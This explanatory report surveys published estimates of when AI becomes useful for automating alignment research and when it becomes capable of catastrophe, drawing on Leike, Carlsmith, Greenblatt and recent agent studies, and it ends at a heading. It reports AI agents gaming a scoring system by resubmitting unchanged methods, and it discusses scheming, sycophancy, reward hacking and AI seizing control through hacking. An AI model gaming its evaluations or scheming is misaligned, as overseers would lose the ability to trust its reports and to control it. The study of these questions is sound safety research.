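# Published estimates of how capable AI must be to be transformatively useful and to be capable of catastrophe

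## What are the two thresholds, and in what terms are they stated?

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outdoes people at most intellectual work. Researchers do not yet know how to make sure that such systems will pursue the goals their developers intend, a problem called alignment. One much-discussed plan is to have AI do much of the alignment research. People would build a system good enough to do the research and safe enough to use, and it would help them make its more powerful successors safe.

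The plan depends on where two thresholds lie. The lower threshold is the capability at which AI becomes transformatively useful, meaning that its labour, if people used it fully, could substantially reduce the risk from later, more capable AI. The upper threshold is the capability at which AI could cause a catastrophe. Authors set their own standards for both usefulness and catastrophe. People hope AI will reach the lower threshold first, as the names suggest, but nothing guarantees that order.

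Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave an early statement of the plan in *Alignment MVP* (2022). MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that does its job. Leike argued that the AI need not be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work faster and try many things in parallel, and because people often find it easier to recognise a good idea than to have one. A year later OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and solve the rest of the problem with its help, all within four years. Leike discussed this plan in episode *24* of the podcast AXRP (2023). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sets the bar at research as good as that of top human experts. He wants AI to do this research because human researchers are slow and scarce, and will probably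 run out of time if they do all the safety work while AI labour makes AI more capable.

It matters which threshold AI reaches first because a system that can already cause a catastrophe is a poor candidate for preventing one. The gap between the thresholds also matters because the useful AI needs time to do its work. Leike noted in 2022 that much alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so an AI that helps with alignment may speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a newer version of the plan, in which vast numbers of AIs at the level of top experts do alignment research before anyone builds anything stronger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, thinks the problem is probably solvable but not in three months, and he does not expect people to solve it in time, according to *AI 2027's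 author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

A sudden jump in capability could also carry AI past both thresholds at once. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers judge that AI progress does not appear to be that discontinuous, so they do not require their safety methods to work on arbitrarily capable systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which limiting an agent's capability averts catastrophe and can still let the agent produce valuable outcomes. It does not estimate this safe and useful range of capability for any real system.

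### Capability, date, use and harm

Both thresholds concern only what an AI can do. Published estimates often mix this with when the AI will be able to do it, what people actually do with it, and how much damage results.

The date for reaching a capability threshold can change without the threshold itself changing. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains the plan just described, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks) from 2030 to 2040, but its definition stays the same. Similarly, when the AI Futures Project reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to an earlier date, he had changed his estimate of when the milestone would be reached, not how hard the milestone is.

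A given gap in capability also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a takeoff period on an index that starts at 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, moving from 0 to 1 takes 18 months. The first half takes about 15 months and the second about 3, because better AI speeds up research. Two thresholds that look far apart on such an index could be a few weeks apart if both lie near the top.

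An AI can be above the lower threshold without making anyone safer, because people may not use it well. Much of Carlsmith's essay is about cases in which AI is capable of top-level alignment research, but people either fail to get that research safely or devote too little computing power, staff or time to it. Estimates of the threshold normally assume that people make good use of the AI they have, which is optimistic for AI companies in a race.

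Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish a capability threshold, defined by what a model can do, from a risk threshold, defined by how likely and how severe a harm can be before it is unacceptable. The two differ because harm depends on more than capability. American aviation rules set a risk threshold for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, at a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues would like AI companies to set a risk threshold first and then work out which capabilities would cause a model to exceed it. For day-to-day decisions, they recommend relying on capability thresholds, since estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable.

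Gan's model puts the same distinction into a formula. The monthly hazard, meaning the rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already, is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having an AI system of a given capability in use, k is the danger added per unit of new capability, speed is the rate at which capability grows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the model's normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Three racing companies cover the capability index in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common speed rule they pass through the same capability levels in 69 months, and the probability is 4.1 percent. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treats it as a scenario input,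 so none of these figures is evidence about the real danger, but they do show that harm depends on much more than the capability level.

### The units

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) works badly as a threshold. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was basically AGI or at least met that definition, Ajeya Cotra and others disagreed, and Cotra used her newsletter Planned Obsolescence to call for clearer milestones. Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022. "Transformative AI" describes an effect on the world without specifying what the AI must be able to do. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, explains it as AI that brings about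 a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Published thresholds mostly use four other units.

Ryan Greenblatt, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, rates an AI by how much it helps an AI company's staff with research and development (R&D). The AI R&D labour acceleration is threefold if the help is worth as much to the company as having its employees work three times faster. The baseline is employees with only the AI systems that were public in January 2023, and Greenblatt allows the company some time, for example six months, to adapt to the new AI.

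Faster labour speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because research also depends on computing power, which companies need both for experiments and for training larger models. To count progress from all sources together, researchers use effective compute, the computation that goes into training a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company finds a method that gets the same result from half the computation, its effective compute doubles with no new chips. If it also doubles its chips, its effective compute quadruples. The overall progress speed-up is the factor by which the growth of effective compute speeds up.

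Greenblatt's rough sum for a threefold labour acceleration gives an idea of the difference. He assumes that two fifths of AI progress come from software and that AI labour speeds up only that part. Tripling the labour adds two units of work to the original one, and he strikes off a quarter of the addition because computing power holds the researchers back:

2/5 × (1 + 2 × 0.75) + 3/5 = 1.6

AI that triples research labour would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. The figure would be 1.8 if a shortage of computing power did not slow research at all, and 1.4 if it removed half of the gain. A "3x" in one paper and a "1.6x" in another may therefore describe the same AI.

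**Job-like milestones.** The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines some milestones by the jobs AI could take over at an AI company. Its automated coder can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. Its superhuman AI researcher can also take over what the group calls research taste, which means choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. A higher milestone, "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Greenblatt's TEDAI has almost the same name but a stricter test. It must beat those experts at virtually all work that a person can do remotely, while being at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much.

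Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* rates AI systems by task length, on a scale called t-AGI. A system is a one-minute AGI, for example, if it beats most human experts on most intellectual tasks when the experts have one minute per task. Answering a quick trivia question belongs at one second, and AISafety.info, an introductory site, puts developing a new app at about one month. The time horizon, which the research organisation METR measures mainly on software tasks, is a narrower measure. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Kokotajlo interprets this to mean that you are better off hiring a person for coding tasks much longer than the horizon and using the model for much shorter ones.

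**Limits in company frameworks.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds this the most common approach in such documents. These thresholds are proxies for danger, chosen because they are easy to check. A model that crosses one has reached the point at which the company promised precautions, which may be well below the upper threshold. Governments have used an even cruder proxy, the amount of computation used in training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and that a US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. Koessler and colleagues accept training computation only as a first filter, because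 it is easy to measure early but is a weak indicator of what the model can do.

### What an estimate can establish

Many thresholds in this field describe a capability that is sufficient but perhaps far greater than necessary. Greenblatt later wrote that he wished he had included AI that fully automates AI research as a separate level, since it probably comes before TEDAI. TEDAI could do that research, ignoring costs, but it must also overcome every other weakness relative to humans, including in vision, and AI research may not require that. Danger may not require general intelligence either. AISafety.info points out that an AI could become uncontrollable through hacking skill alone, or through skill at manipulating people.

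If a capability is sufficient for both usefulness and catastrophe, both thresholds lie at or below it, but either could come first. To show that AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, one needs a capability sufficient for usefulness that sits below a capability *necessary* for catastrophe on the same scale. The necessary condition is harder to defend, because that requires ruling out every other route to catastrophe, including routes nobody has thought of.

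Some of the numbers are measured, and others are guesses or assumptions. METR measures a model's time horizon by running the model on tasks. The AI Futures Project says it is guessing at the horizon a model would need to replace a company's coders, and the range is wide. Kokotajlo asks, "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?" Gan stipulates that three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of his capability index, which is legitimate in a model of how companies race but is not a finding about where danger begins. Companies also choose their own limits, but then test their models against them.

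Few authors give both thresholds. Leike described how good AI must be to help with alignment but gave no level at which it becomes catastrophic, while company frameworks concentrate on dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project built its milestones to forecast dates. Gan puts usefulness and danger on one index, but he does so by assumption, in order to study competition between companies. He assumes that the hazard runs from the automated coder up to TED-AI and then stops, for example because a TED-AI that is still under control can help align its successors. Comparing the thresholds therefore means taking the useful level from one author and the dangerous level from another, who had a different purpose and often used a different unit, and then converting. The conversions are mostly guesses. Greenblatt, for example, lists the task length that matches a threefold labour acceleration as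 "4 hours (???)".

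## How capable must an AI be to be transformatively useful?

How capable an AI must be depends on what people want it to do. An AI that helps safety researchers run their experiments can be much weaker than one that replaces them, and the published proposals fall at several points between the two.

Leike first proposed using AI to speed up alignment research in March 2022, in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and he set a fairly low bar. The AI had to be useful for that research and aligned well enough for that one job. It did not need to act in the real world or browse the internet, and it could even withhold some of its knowledge, as long as it sometimes told researchers something helpful. The "roughly human-level" researcher that OpenAI wanted a year later was a higher bar, because it would also have to choose problems and interpret results, which an assistant can leave to someone else.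 Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he thought the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

OpenAI's team lasted less than a year. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about three years before its deadline. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he has since co-written one of the first tests of automated alignment research. OpenAI later returned to the idea. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* recounts that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI wants that researcher to advance deep learning as well as alignment, which was the earlier project's only goal.

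Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, define transformatively useful AI as AI whose labour could substantially reduce the risk from later AI. They leave open how skilled it must be. Cheap and plentiful AI assistants might already qualify if safety work mainly lacks people to run experiments, but no number of them would be enough if it mainly lacks good ideas.

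Carlsmith borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" but sets a higher standard, that of top human experts, which the AI must safely meet in *all* the intellectual tasks of alignment research. He argues that an alignment MVP is a better target than aligned superintelligence. It can't be harder to build, so if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP. They might also be able to build the MVP when they couldn't build the superintelligence, and they would then have expert help that works much faster than they do. Carlsmith thinks the MVP is much easier to build, though he grants that others dispute this.

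The most demanding aim is what Carlsmith calls "hand-off", when people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. A company could have an alignment MVP without reaching hand-off if its AI researchers ran continuously while human staff read the results as they came in and intervened when something looked wrong. Carlsmith thinks people could in principle still add to safety this way even if the AI were well beyond human level. Hand-off therefore depends on trust as much as on ability. Developers might hand off to one AI but not to another with identical skills if they had good evidence about the motives of only the first. None of these aims requires a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that stops anyone from building dangerous AI.

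### Research that people can check, and research that they can't

Carlsmith's 2025 essay divides research by how people judge its quality. This matters for capability because developers train AI on such judgements. If they can tell good work from bad, they can reward the good work, or at least keep adjusting the system until it improves. Otherwise, they may get an AI that flatters their prejudices or games the test, or output they don't know how to judge.

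Research is easiest to check when its progress can be measured by a number. Carlsmith calls this "number-go-up" work. It includes much of the research that makes AI more capable and some alignment research, such as training a model to cheat less often on its tasks. This kind of research is the closest to ordinary engineering, since someone has already decided what counts as better.

A larger part of alignment research resembles what Carlsmith calls normal science. Researchers have found, for instance, that training a language model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. They can't use a single score to judge whether such an experiment was worth doing or what explains the result, but others can repeat it, propose rival explanations and test their predictions. Sciences that work this way have a good record of reaching agreement, and Carlsmith expects this kind of alignment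 research to be about as hard to automate as physics or biology. Alignment research also has some advantages over those fields, because researchers can inspect and alter every part of a model and run experiments at computer speed.

The part that worries Carlsmith is conceptual research, where people can only think and argue about a claim because no experiment or proof will settle it before they have to act. His examples include working out how an AI might come to threaten its developers, criticising safety methods that nobody can test yet, and writing the overall argument that a system is safe. He defines the category by how people can check the work, not by how clever it is. Einstein's theory of relativity is therefore excluded, although it was a great conceptual advance, because mathematics and observation could test it. The category does include philosophy and long-range forecasting, where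 experts go on disagreeing for decades.

How far this moves the lower threshold depends on how much conceptual research the job needs. Some people in the field think conceptual work is nearly irrelevant, in which case AI that does excellent experimental research would be enough. Carlsmith assumes that the full path to safe superintelligence needs a good deal of conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, mainly by doing much more experimental research of the present kind. If so, the plan could start with AI that matches top experts only at experimental alignment research, which is a lower bar than the alignment MVP itself.

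Such AI could then help people learn to check conceptual work. Carlsmith suggests, for example, keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists who know little string theory would then try to reach those results with the AI's help, using methods such as having two AIs argue opposite sides. If the physicists reliably reached the right answers, that would be some reason to trust the same methods on questions where nobody knows the answer. Carlsmith admits that philosophy and forecasting offer fewer settled answers to test against.

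Two things could push the threshold back up. If building an alignment MVP requires serious conceptual advances, people must either make them unaided or get them from AI that is not yet at expert level. Developers might also be able to get good judgement on unmeasurable questions only by training AI on measurable ones until it is capable enough for the skill to carry over. Carlsmith notes that this could require much more powerful and general systems, with a greater danger of scheming (secretly working against their developers). That would move the lower threshold towards the upper one.

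Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are less hopeful about starting with experimental work. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they consider a plan in which developers confirm that their agents are not scheming, then start by having them write code, run experiments and design evaluations. They argue that even honest agents could produce safety assessments that are convincing but catastrophically wrong, because alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. Carlsmith concedes that even the case for trusting an alignment MVP is partly a conceptual project, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. He and the Institute's researchers disagree about whether people can make that judgement mostly by themselves.

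Carlsmith also considers which threshold comes first, and expects any AI capable of taking control from humans to be capable of top-level alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. But an AI that was exceptionally good at hacking might take control first and learn alignment later. The argument also covers only catastrophes in which AI escapes human control, not those in which people deliberately use AI to do harm.

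### What AI could do in 2026

AI already helps with alignment research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that current models, given a description and some supervision, can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results. Companies also use models to study the inner workings of other models and to look for attempted misuse. Transformer places all this on the lowest of four levels of automation proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton. At that level, people write the procedure and AI carries out some of the steps.

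OpenAI claims somewhat more. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. The company used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task requested by its research staff would take a person and whether the agent had completed it. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks of four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than "a few days", and OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex.

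The intern is therefore relevant to the least demanding aim, Leike's original one, which is to speed up people who remain in charge. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. Figures for the whole research organisation, such as 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, measure how much work its staff give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The automated researcher planned for March 2028 is closer to an alignment MVP. OpenAI says it could also serve as a safety or alignment researcher and would work under human supervision, so it would not amount to hand-off.

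In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* introduced AI agents that do alignment research. The accompanying study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, tested the agents on a single open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran the experiments, and did better than human researchers.

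In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safety training). The models to be fixed were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score. It could also see the other agents' results and build on them. Agents were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and methods that noticeably damaged the small model's general abilities were disqualified.

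Each method's score, combined over three to five tests, was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour. The best methods' scores ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its success is measured. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test that the agents never saw, and the methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

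Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison is lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, and a single trial run might have shown some of those people what to change. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result is used for comparison. On deception, according to Anthropic, the six human proposals closed 20 percent of the gap on average and the agents closed 85 percent, but the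 agents' best method did only about 20 percent better than the best human one.

Human ideas did not help the agents either. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This is weak evidence that the agents have good research judgement, because working on a failure that has a score and a large literature doesn't require much of it. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods were variations on one published technique.

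Another experiment comes close to what the plan needs, AI that aligns its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best solution closed 65 percent of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But these results come from the same automated audit that Sonnet was optimising for. The audit covered only the ten chosen failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through heavy further training on other tasks.

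In Carlsmith's terms, all of this is number-go-up research. It shows that AI can do one part of an alignment researcher's job quickly, for about $4 an hour. Whether that makes the AI transformatively useful depends on how much of the danger comes from failures people can already measure. Chen and colleagues point out that new or very rare failures have no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to work on.

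Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on research that has no score to raise. They gave it the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. One question, from a team that included UK AI Security Institute staff, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike the data it was built to handle. The agent, built on Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and access to computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

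They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, though nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' opening hypotheses were also close to the authors' own, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and settled for negative results. On the personas question, the agent had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

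The test covered only two papers, and the graders may have been biased, because they knew an AI had written the work and they had their own way of answering the question. But the grades are so low that bias is unlikely to explain them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

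The study is relevant to the alignment MVP, and its result is less encouraging than Anthropic's, even though both used Opus 4.8. The set-ups differed in many ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the pattern fits Carlsmith's account. The model did well when it had a score showing which ideas worked, and badly when it had to judge that for itself. Both questions Kirgis and colleagues chose are normal science, which people can check by experiment. Opus 4.8 therefore seems to have fallen short of even the lower bar in Carlsmith's two-step plan, without being tested on conceptual research.

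How long that shortfall lasts may depend on whether judging research is easier than producing it, as Leike has argued. The agents had other AIs review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the flaws that the human experts later found most damning, but mixed them in with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text and never rethought the experiments. AI as Normal Technology, the team's own newsletter, reports that the researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could train agents on their verdicts, and Kirgis and colleagues think that progress might then be quick. Their experiment can't show whether AI reviewers have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive.

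## How do levels of research speed-up lead from useful AI to AI that outdoes every expert?

In late 2024, Greenblatt proposed a scale for the stages between AI that helps researchers and AI that makes them unnecessary. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines four levels: AI that speeds up an AI company's research labour threefold ("3x AI"), AI that speeds it up tenfold ("10x AI"), AI that outdoes every expert ("TEDAI"), and "very generally superhuman AI". He based the scale on AI research because an AI that greatly speeds up that work could quickly lead to far more capable AI.

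An AI's labour factor is how many times faster the company's staff would have to work to make up for losing it. In the comparison, the company can spend as much on running the new AI as it spends on salaries, so results that would take a hundred times the payroll don't count. A commenter on the post thought some such limit was unavoidable, because recent models can use enormous amounts of computation on one problem and "succeeds at the task" means little unless the cost is stated. The comparison also assumes that while the company adapts to the AI, staff learn to use it widely but don't train it further or find new ways to draw out its abilities. For simplicity, Greenblatt leaves out hardware research.

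Everything in the following table is a guess of Greenblatt's, and he put three question marks after both of the shorter task lengths.

| Level | How smart it feels | Overall progress speed-up | Task length (t-AGI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | A junior engineer in the bottom quarter of Google's new hires | 1.6 | 4 hours |
| 10x AI | A median engineer at a top AI company | 3.2 | 2 days |
| TEDAI | A top human expert | Very unclear, perhaps 15 | More than a year |
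| Very generally superhuman AI | Much smarter than any human | No guess | No guess |

The 3x AI knows far more than the junior engineer, works much faster, doesn't give up, and is better at working through a software problem on its own, but it also does some really stupid things. It helps by working alongside people and by taking on longer jobs, asking for help when needed. The 10x AI has the same advantages and is still a little less robust than a person. Since it is only about as smart as the people it works with, most of the tenfold gain has to come from its speed, knowledge and persistence.

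The descriptions of smartness are the least reliable part of the scale. One commenter thought that OpenAI's o3 plausibly felt as smart as a Google junior hire at the 60th percentile, which is well above the description of a 3x AI. Yet Greenblatt put the labour factor at only about 1.55 in April 2026, when much stronger models existed. His explanation, given in August 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, was that AI could by then match people who are mediocre at machine-learning research, but such people aren't much help.

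TEDAI has the most careful definition. The experts it must beat, like the staff in the labour comparison, can use only the AI available in January 2023. Otherwise an expert could simply defer to an AI, and the test would compare the AI with itself. Greenblatt originally required TEDAI to cost half as much as the expert, but now allows it to cost up to five times as much. He changed the limit because, once AI outdoes the experts, their wages should fall and the price of computing power should rise until employers hardly care which they hire, so the AI might never stay at half the expert's cost. In 2026 he added that TEDAI must also beat the experts in any reasonably important field of research and development, as long as the work is remote.

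The labour factor might be above 30 at this level, but Greenblatt thinks the number becomes less useful once people have nothing left to add. He says almost nothing about the level above TEDAI, except that he expects 3x AI to arrive more than a year before it.

### From faster labour to faster progress

Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 for the 3x AI comes from a general formula. With L for the labour factor and t for what he calls the compute bottleneck tax, it is

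overall speed-up = 2/5 × ((L − 1) × (1 − t) + 1) + 3/5

The tax is the share of the extra labour wasted because researchers lack the computing power to use it, and 2/5 is software's share of AI progress. For a 10x AI, the result is 4.6 with no tax and 2.8 with a 50 percent tax.

Greenblatt's preferred figure of 3.2 for the 10x AI implies a tax of about 39 percent, higher than the 25 percent he uses for the 3x AI. He expects this rise and compares it to income tax brackets, since the first doubling of research labour loses little to a shortage of computing power and the fourth loses much more.

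In the same passage, Greenblatt also offers a rougher rule that takes the square root of the labour factor. Tripling the labour then makes software progress 1.73 times as fast, and overall progress 2/5 × 1.73 + 3/5, or about 1.3 times as fast. For a 10x AI, overall progress is about 1.9 times as fast. A year's progress with that AI would therefore take over six months under the square-root rule, compared with under four months under the earlier rule. Greenblatt calls the square root a reasonable starting guess, so he left this range open.

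This gap is a good reason to define the levels by labour, as he does. If a threshold were set at "overall progress three times as fast", people who agreed about everything an AI could do would still disagree about whether it had reached the threshold. But how much time there would be to use a 10x AI before something stronger arrives depends on the overall speed-up, which is much less certain.

Greenblatt published three posts in one week of April 2026 that revise parts of this picture. He reworked the formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, after Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Claude Mythos Preview model. He starts from the idea that if staff ran X times faster and also had X times the computing power for experiments, research would go X times faster. He then divides the credit between the two:

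software progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With computing power unchanged, a labour factor of 4 makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt now attributes two thirds of AI progress to software, up from two fifths, so he estimates that overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. To double the overall rate, a company would need a labour factor of about 5.3. The lower half of this table applies the new formula to the old levels.

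| Rule | Software's share of progress | 3x AI | 10x AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 formula, no tax | 2/5 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 2024 formula, Greenblatt's preferred figure | 2/5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 2024 formula, 50 percent tax | 2/5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 2024 square root | 2/5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 2026 formula, exponent 0.55 | 2/3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2026 formula, exponent 0.3 | 2/3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2026 formula, exponent 0.7 | 2/3 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

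An exponent of 0.55 is close to a square root (0.5), so Greenblatt has moved most of the way to the more pessimistic of his two original rules. The result for a 3x AI is almost unchanged, but mostly by coincidence, because he has also raised software's share, which has the opposite effect. He also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the result for a 10x AI anywhere between 1.7 and 3.7.

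Neither formula is very informative about TEDAI. Greenblatt trusts the new one only for labour factors below about 30. The 15-fold overall speed-up for TEDAI comes from other people's rough calculations, and the 2024 formula gives that figure only at a labour factor of 36 with no bottleneck.

### What should count as acceleration?

The definition later proved hard to apply to AI that companies use inside the training process. A commenter pointed out that companies train reasoning models with a lot of help from earlier models, which generate data and grade answers. Staff working at double speed without this help might be unable to build a comparable model at all. In that case, the earlier model was already worth more than doubling the staff's speed, although nobody would have called it a 2x AI.

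Greenblatt replied that he meant to count only work that employees do or typically would do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. He suggested a narrower alternative: measuring how much AI speeds up research engineering, which researchers could do with controlled trials. The commenter then raised the opposite worry, that an AI might be unremarkable at the work people do but so good at mass-producing training exercises for other AIs that it set off runaway progress while its labour factor was still below 2. The exchange ended with an added criterion, under which an AI would also qualify if overall AI progress were more than 1.5 times as fast as before. This criterion brings back the dependence on computing power that Greenblatt had wanted to avoid, but without it the scale can miss the runaway progress he designed it to warn about.

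Speed-up is also easy to measure in the wrong way. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimates that AI tools were worth as much to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as working 1.6 times faster. He thinks that if those engineers had estimated how much longer their current work would take without AI, they might have said anywhere from 3 to 20 times. People with AI tools shift towards tasks the tools are good at, including low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped and tasks they lack the skill to do alone. Those tasks would be very slow without AI, but people without AI would have chosen a different set of tasks. Code written with AI is also sloppier, and often nobody understands it well.

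Greenblatt now calls his measure "serial labour acceleration", to distinguish it from the gain a company would get by hiring more people. Tripling the number of employees helps much less than tripling their speed, because some work has to happen in sequence. Similarly, an AI that writes 90 percent of a company's code doesn't necessarily make its staff close to ten times faster.

A reader of Redwood Research's blog thought that even the serial measure was not ideal. Staff who ran four times faster without AI would still find writing code by hand time-consuming, so they would write less code than AI-assisted staff and do more of other things. The two companies in the thought experiment would therefore do different work, and someone has to judge whether the results are equally valuable. That judgement is manageable when the labour factor is 1.5, but at 10 it requires imagining a company unlike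 any that exists.

### Full automation probably comes before TEDAI

The original scale has no separate level for AI that can take over AI research, but Greenblatt uses two such levels in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

The lower one is parity, an idea Greenblatt takes from Ajeya Cotra. A company reaches parity in AI research when it would be better off firing all its human AI researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. People might still be useful at that point, and firing them would slow research somewhat, while under full automation it would slow research by only about 5 percent. Greenblatt gives parity a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and full automation about 26 percent, so he evidently expects little time between them.

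TEDAI is further off because it can't have any serious weakness left. If parity comes before 2035, his median guess is that TEDAI follows about 1.75 years later. His median dates for the two milestones are about 3.5 years apart. These estimates are consistent because either stage could take a very long time, and the possible delays add up, pushing TEDAI's median date back by more than the typical gap.

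There are good reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. Companies are trying hard to automate it, and Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that much of it is easy to practise and check. An AI can train a small model, see whether the result improved, and try again. Partial progress is visible, which it often isn't in a mathematical proof, and separate improvements usually add together. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that this covers ideas that change how people approach a problem, such as scaling laws, which let developers predict how a model improves with more data and computation. Greenblatt thinks machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does. He thinks AI mainly lacks good instincts about the details of experiments, and he sees those improving.

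In the same interview he guessed that AI able to beat people at any job, even one it has to learn on the spot, would probably come within a year of full automation. But he also expects automation to produce four or five years of AI progress in a single year. Five years of progress at the ordinary pace is roughly the difference between GPT-3, released in 2020, and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The AI that first automates AI research could therefore be far less capable than TEDAI even if the two arrive months apart. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator*, following Greenblatt, notes that progress would speed up even if AI improving itself could not sustain acceleration with a fixed supply of chips.

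### Where usefulness and danger fall on the scale

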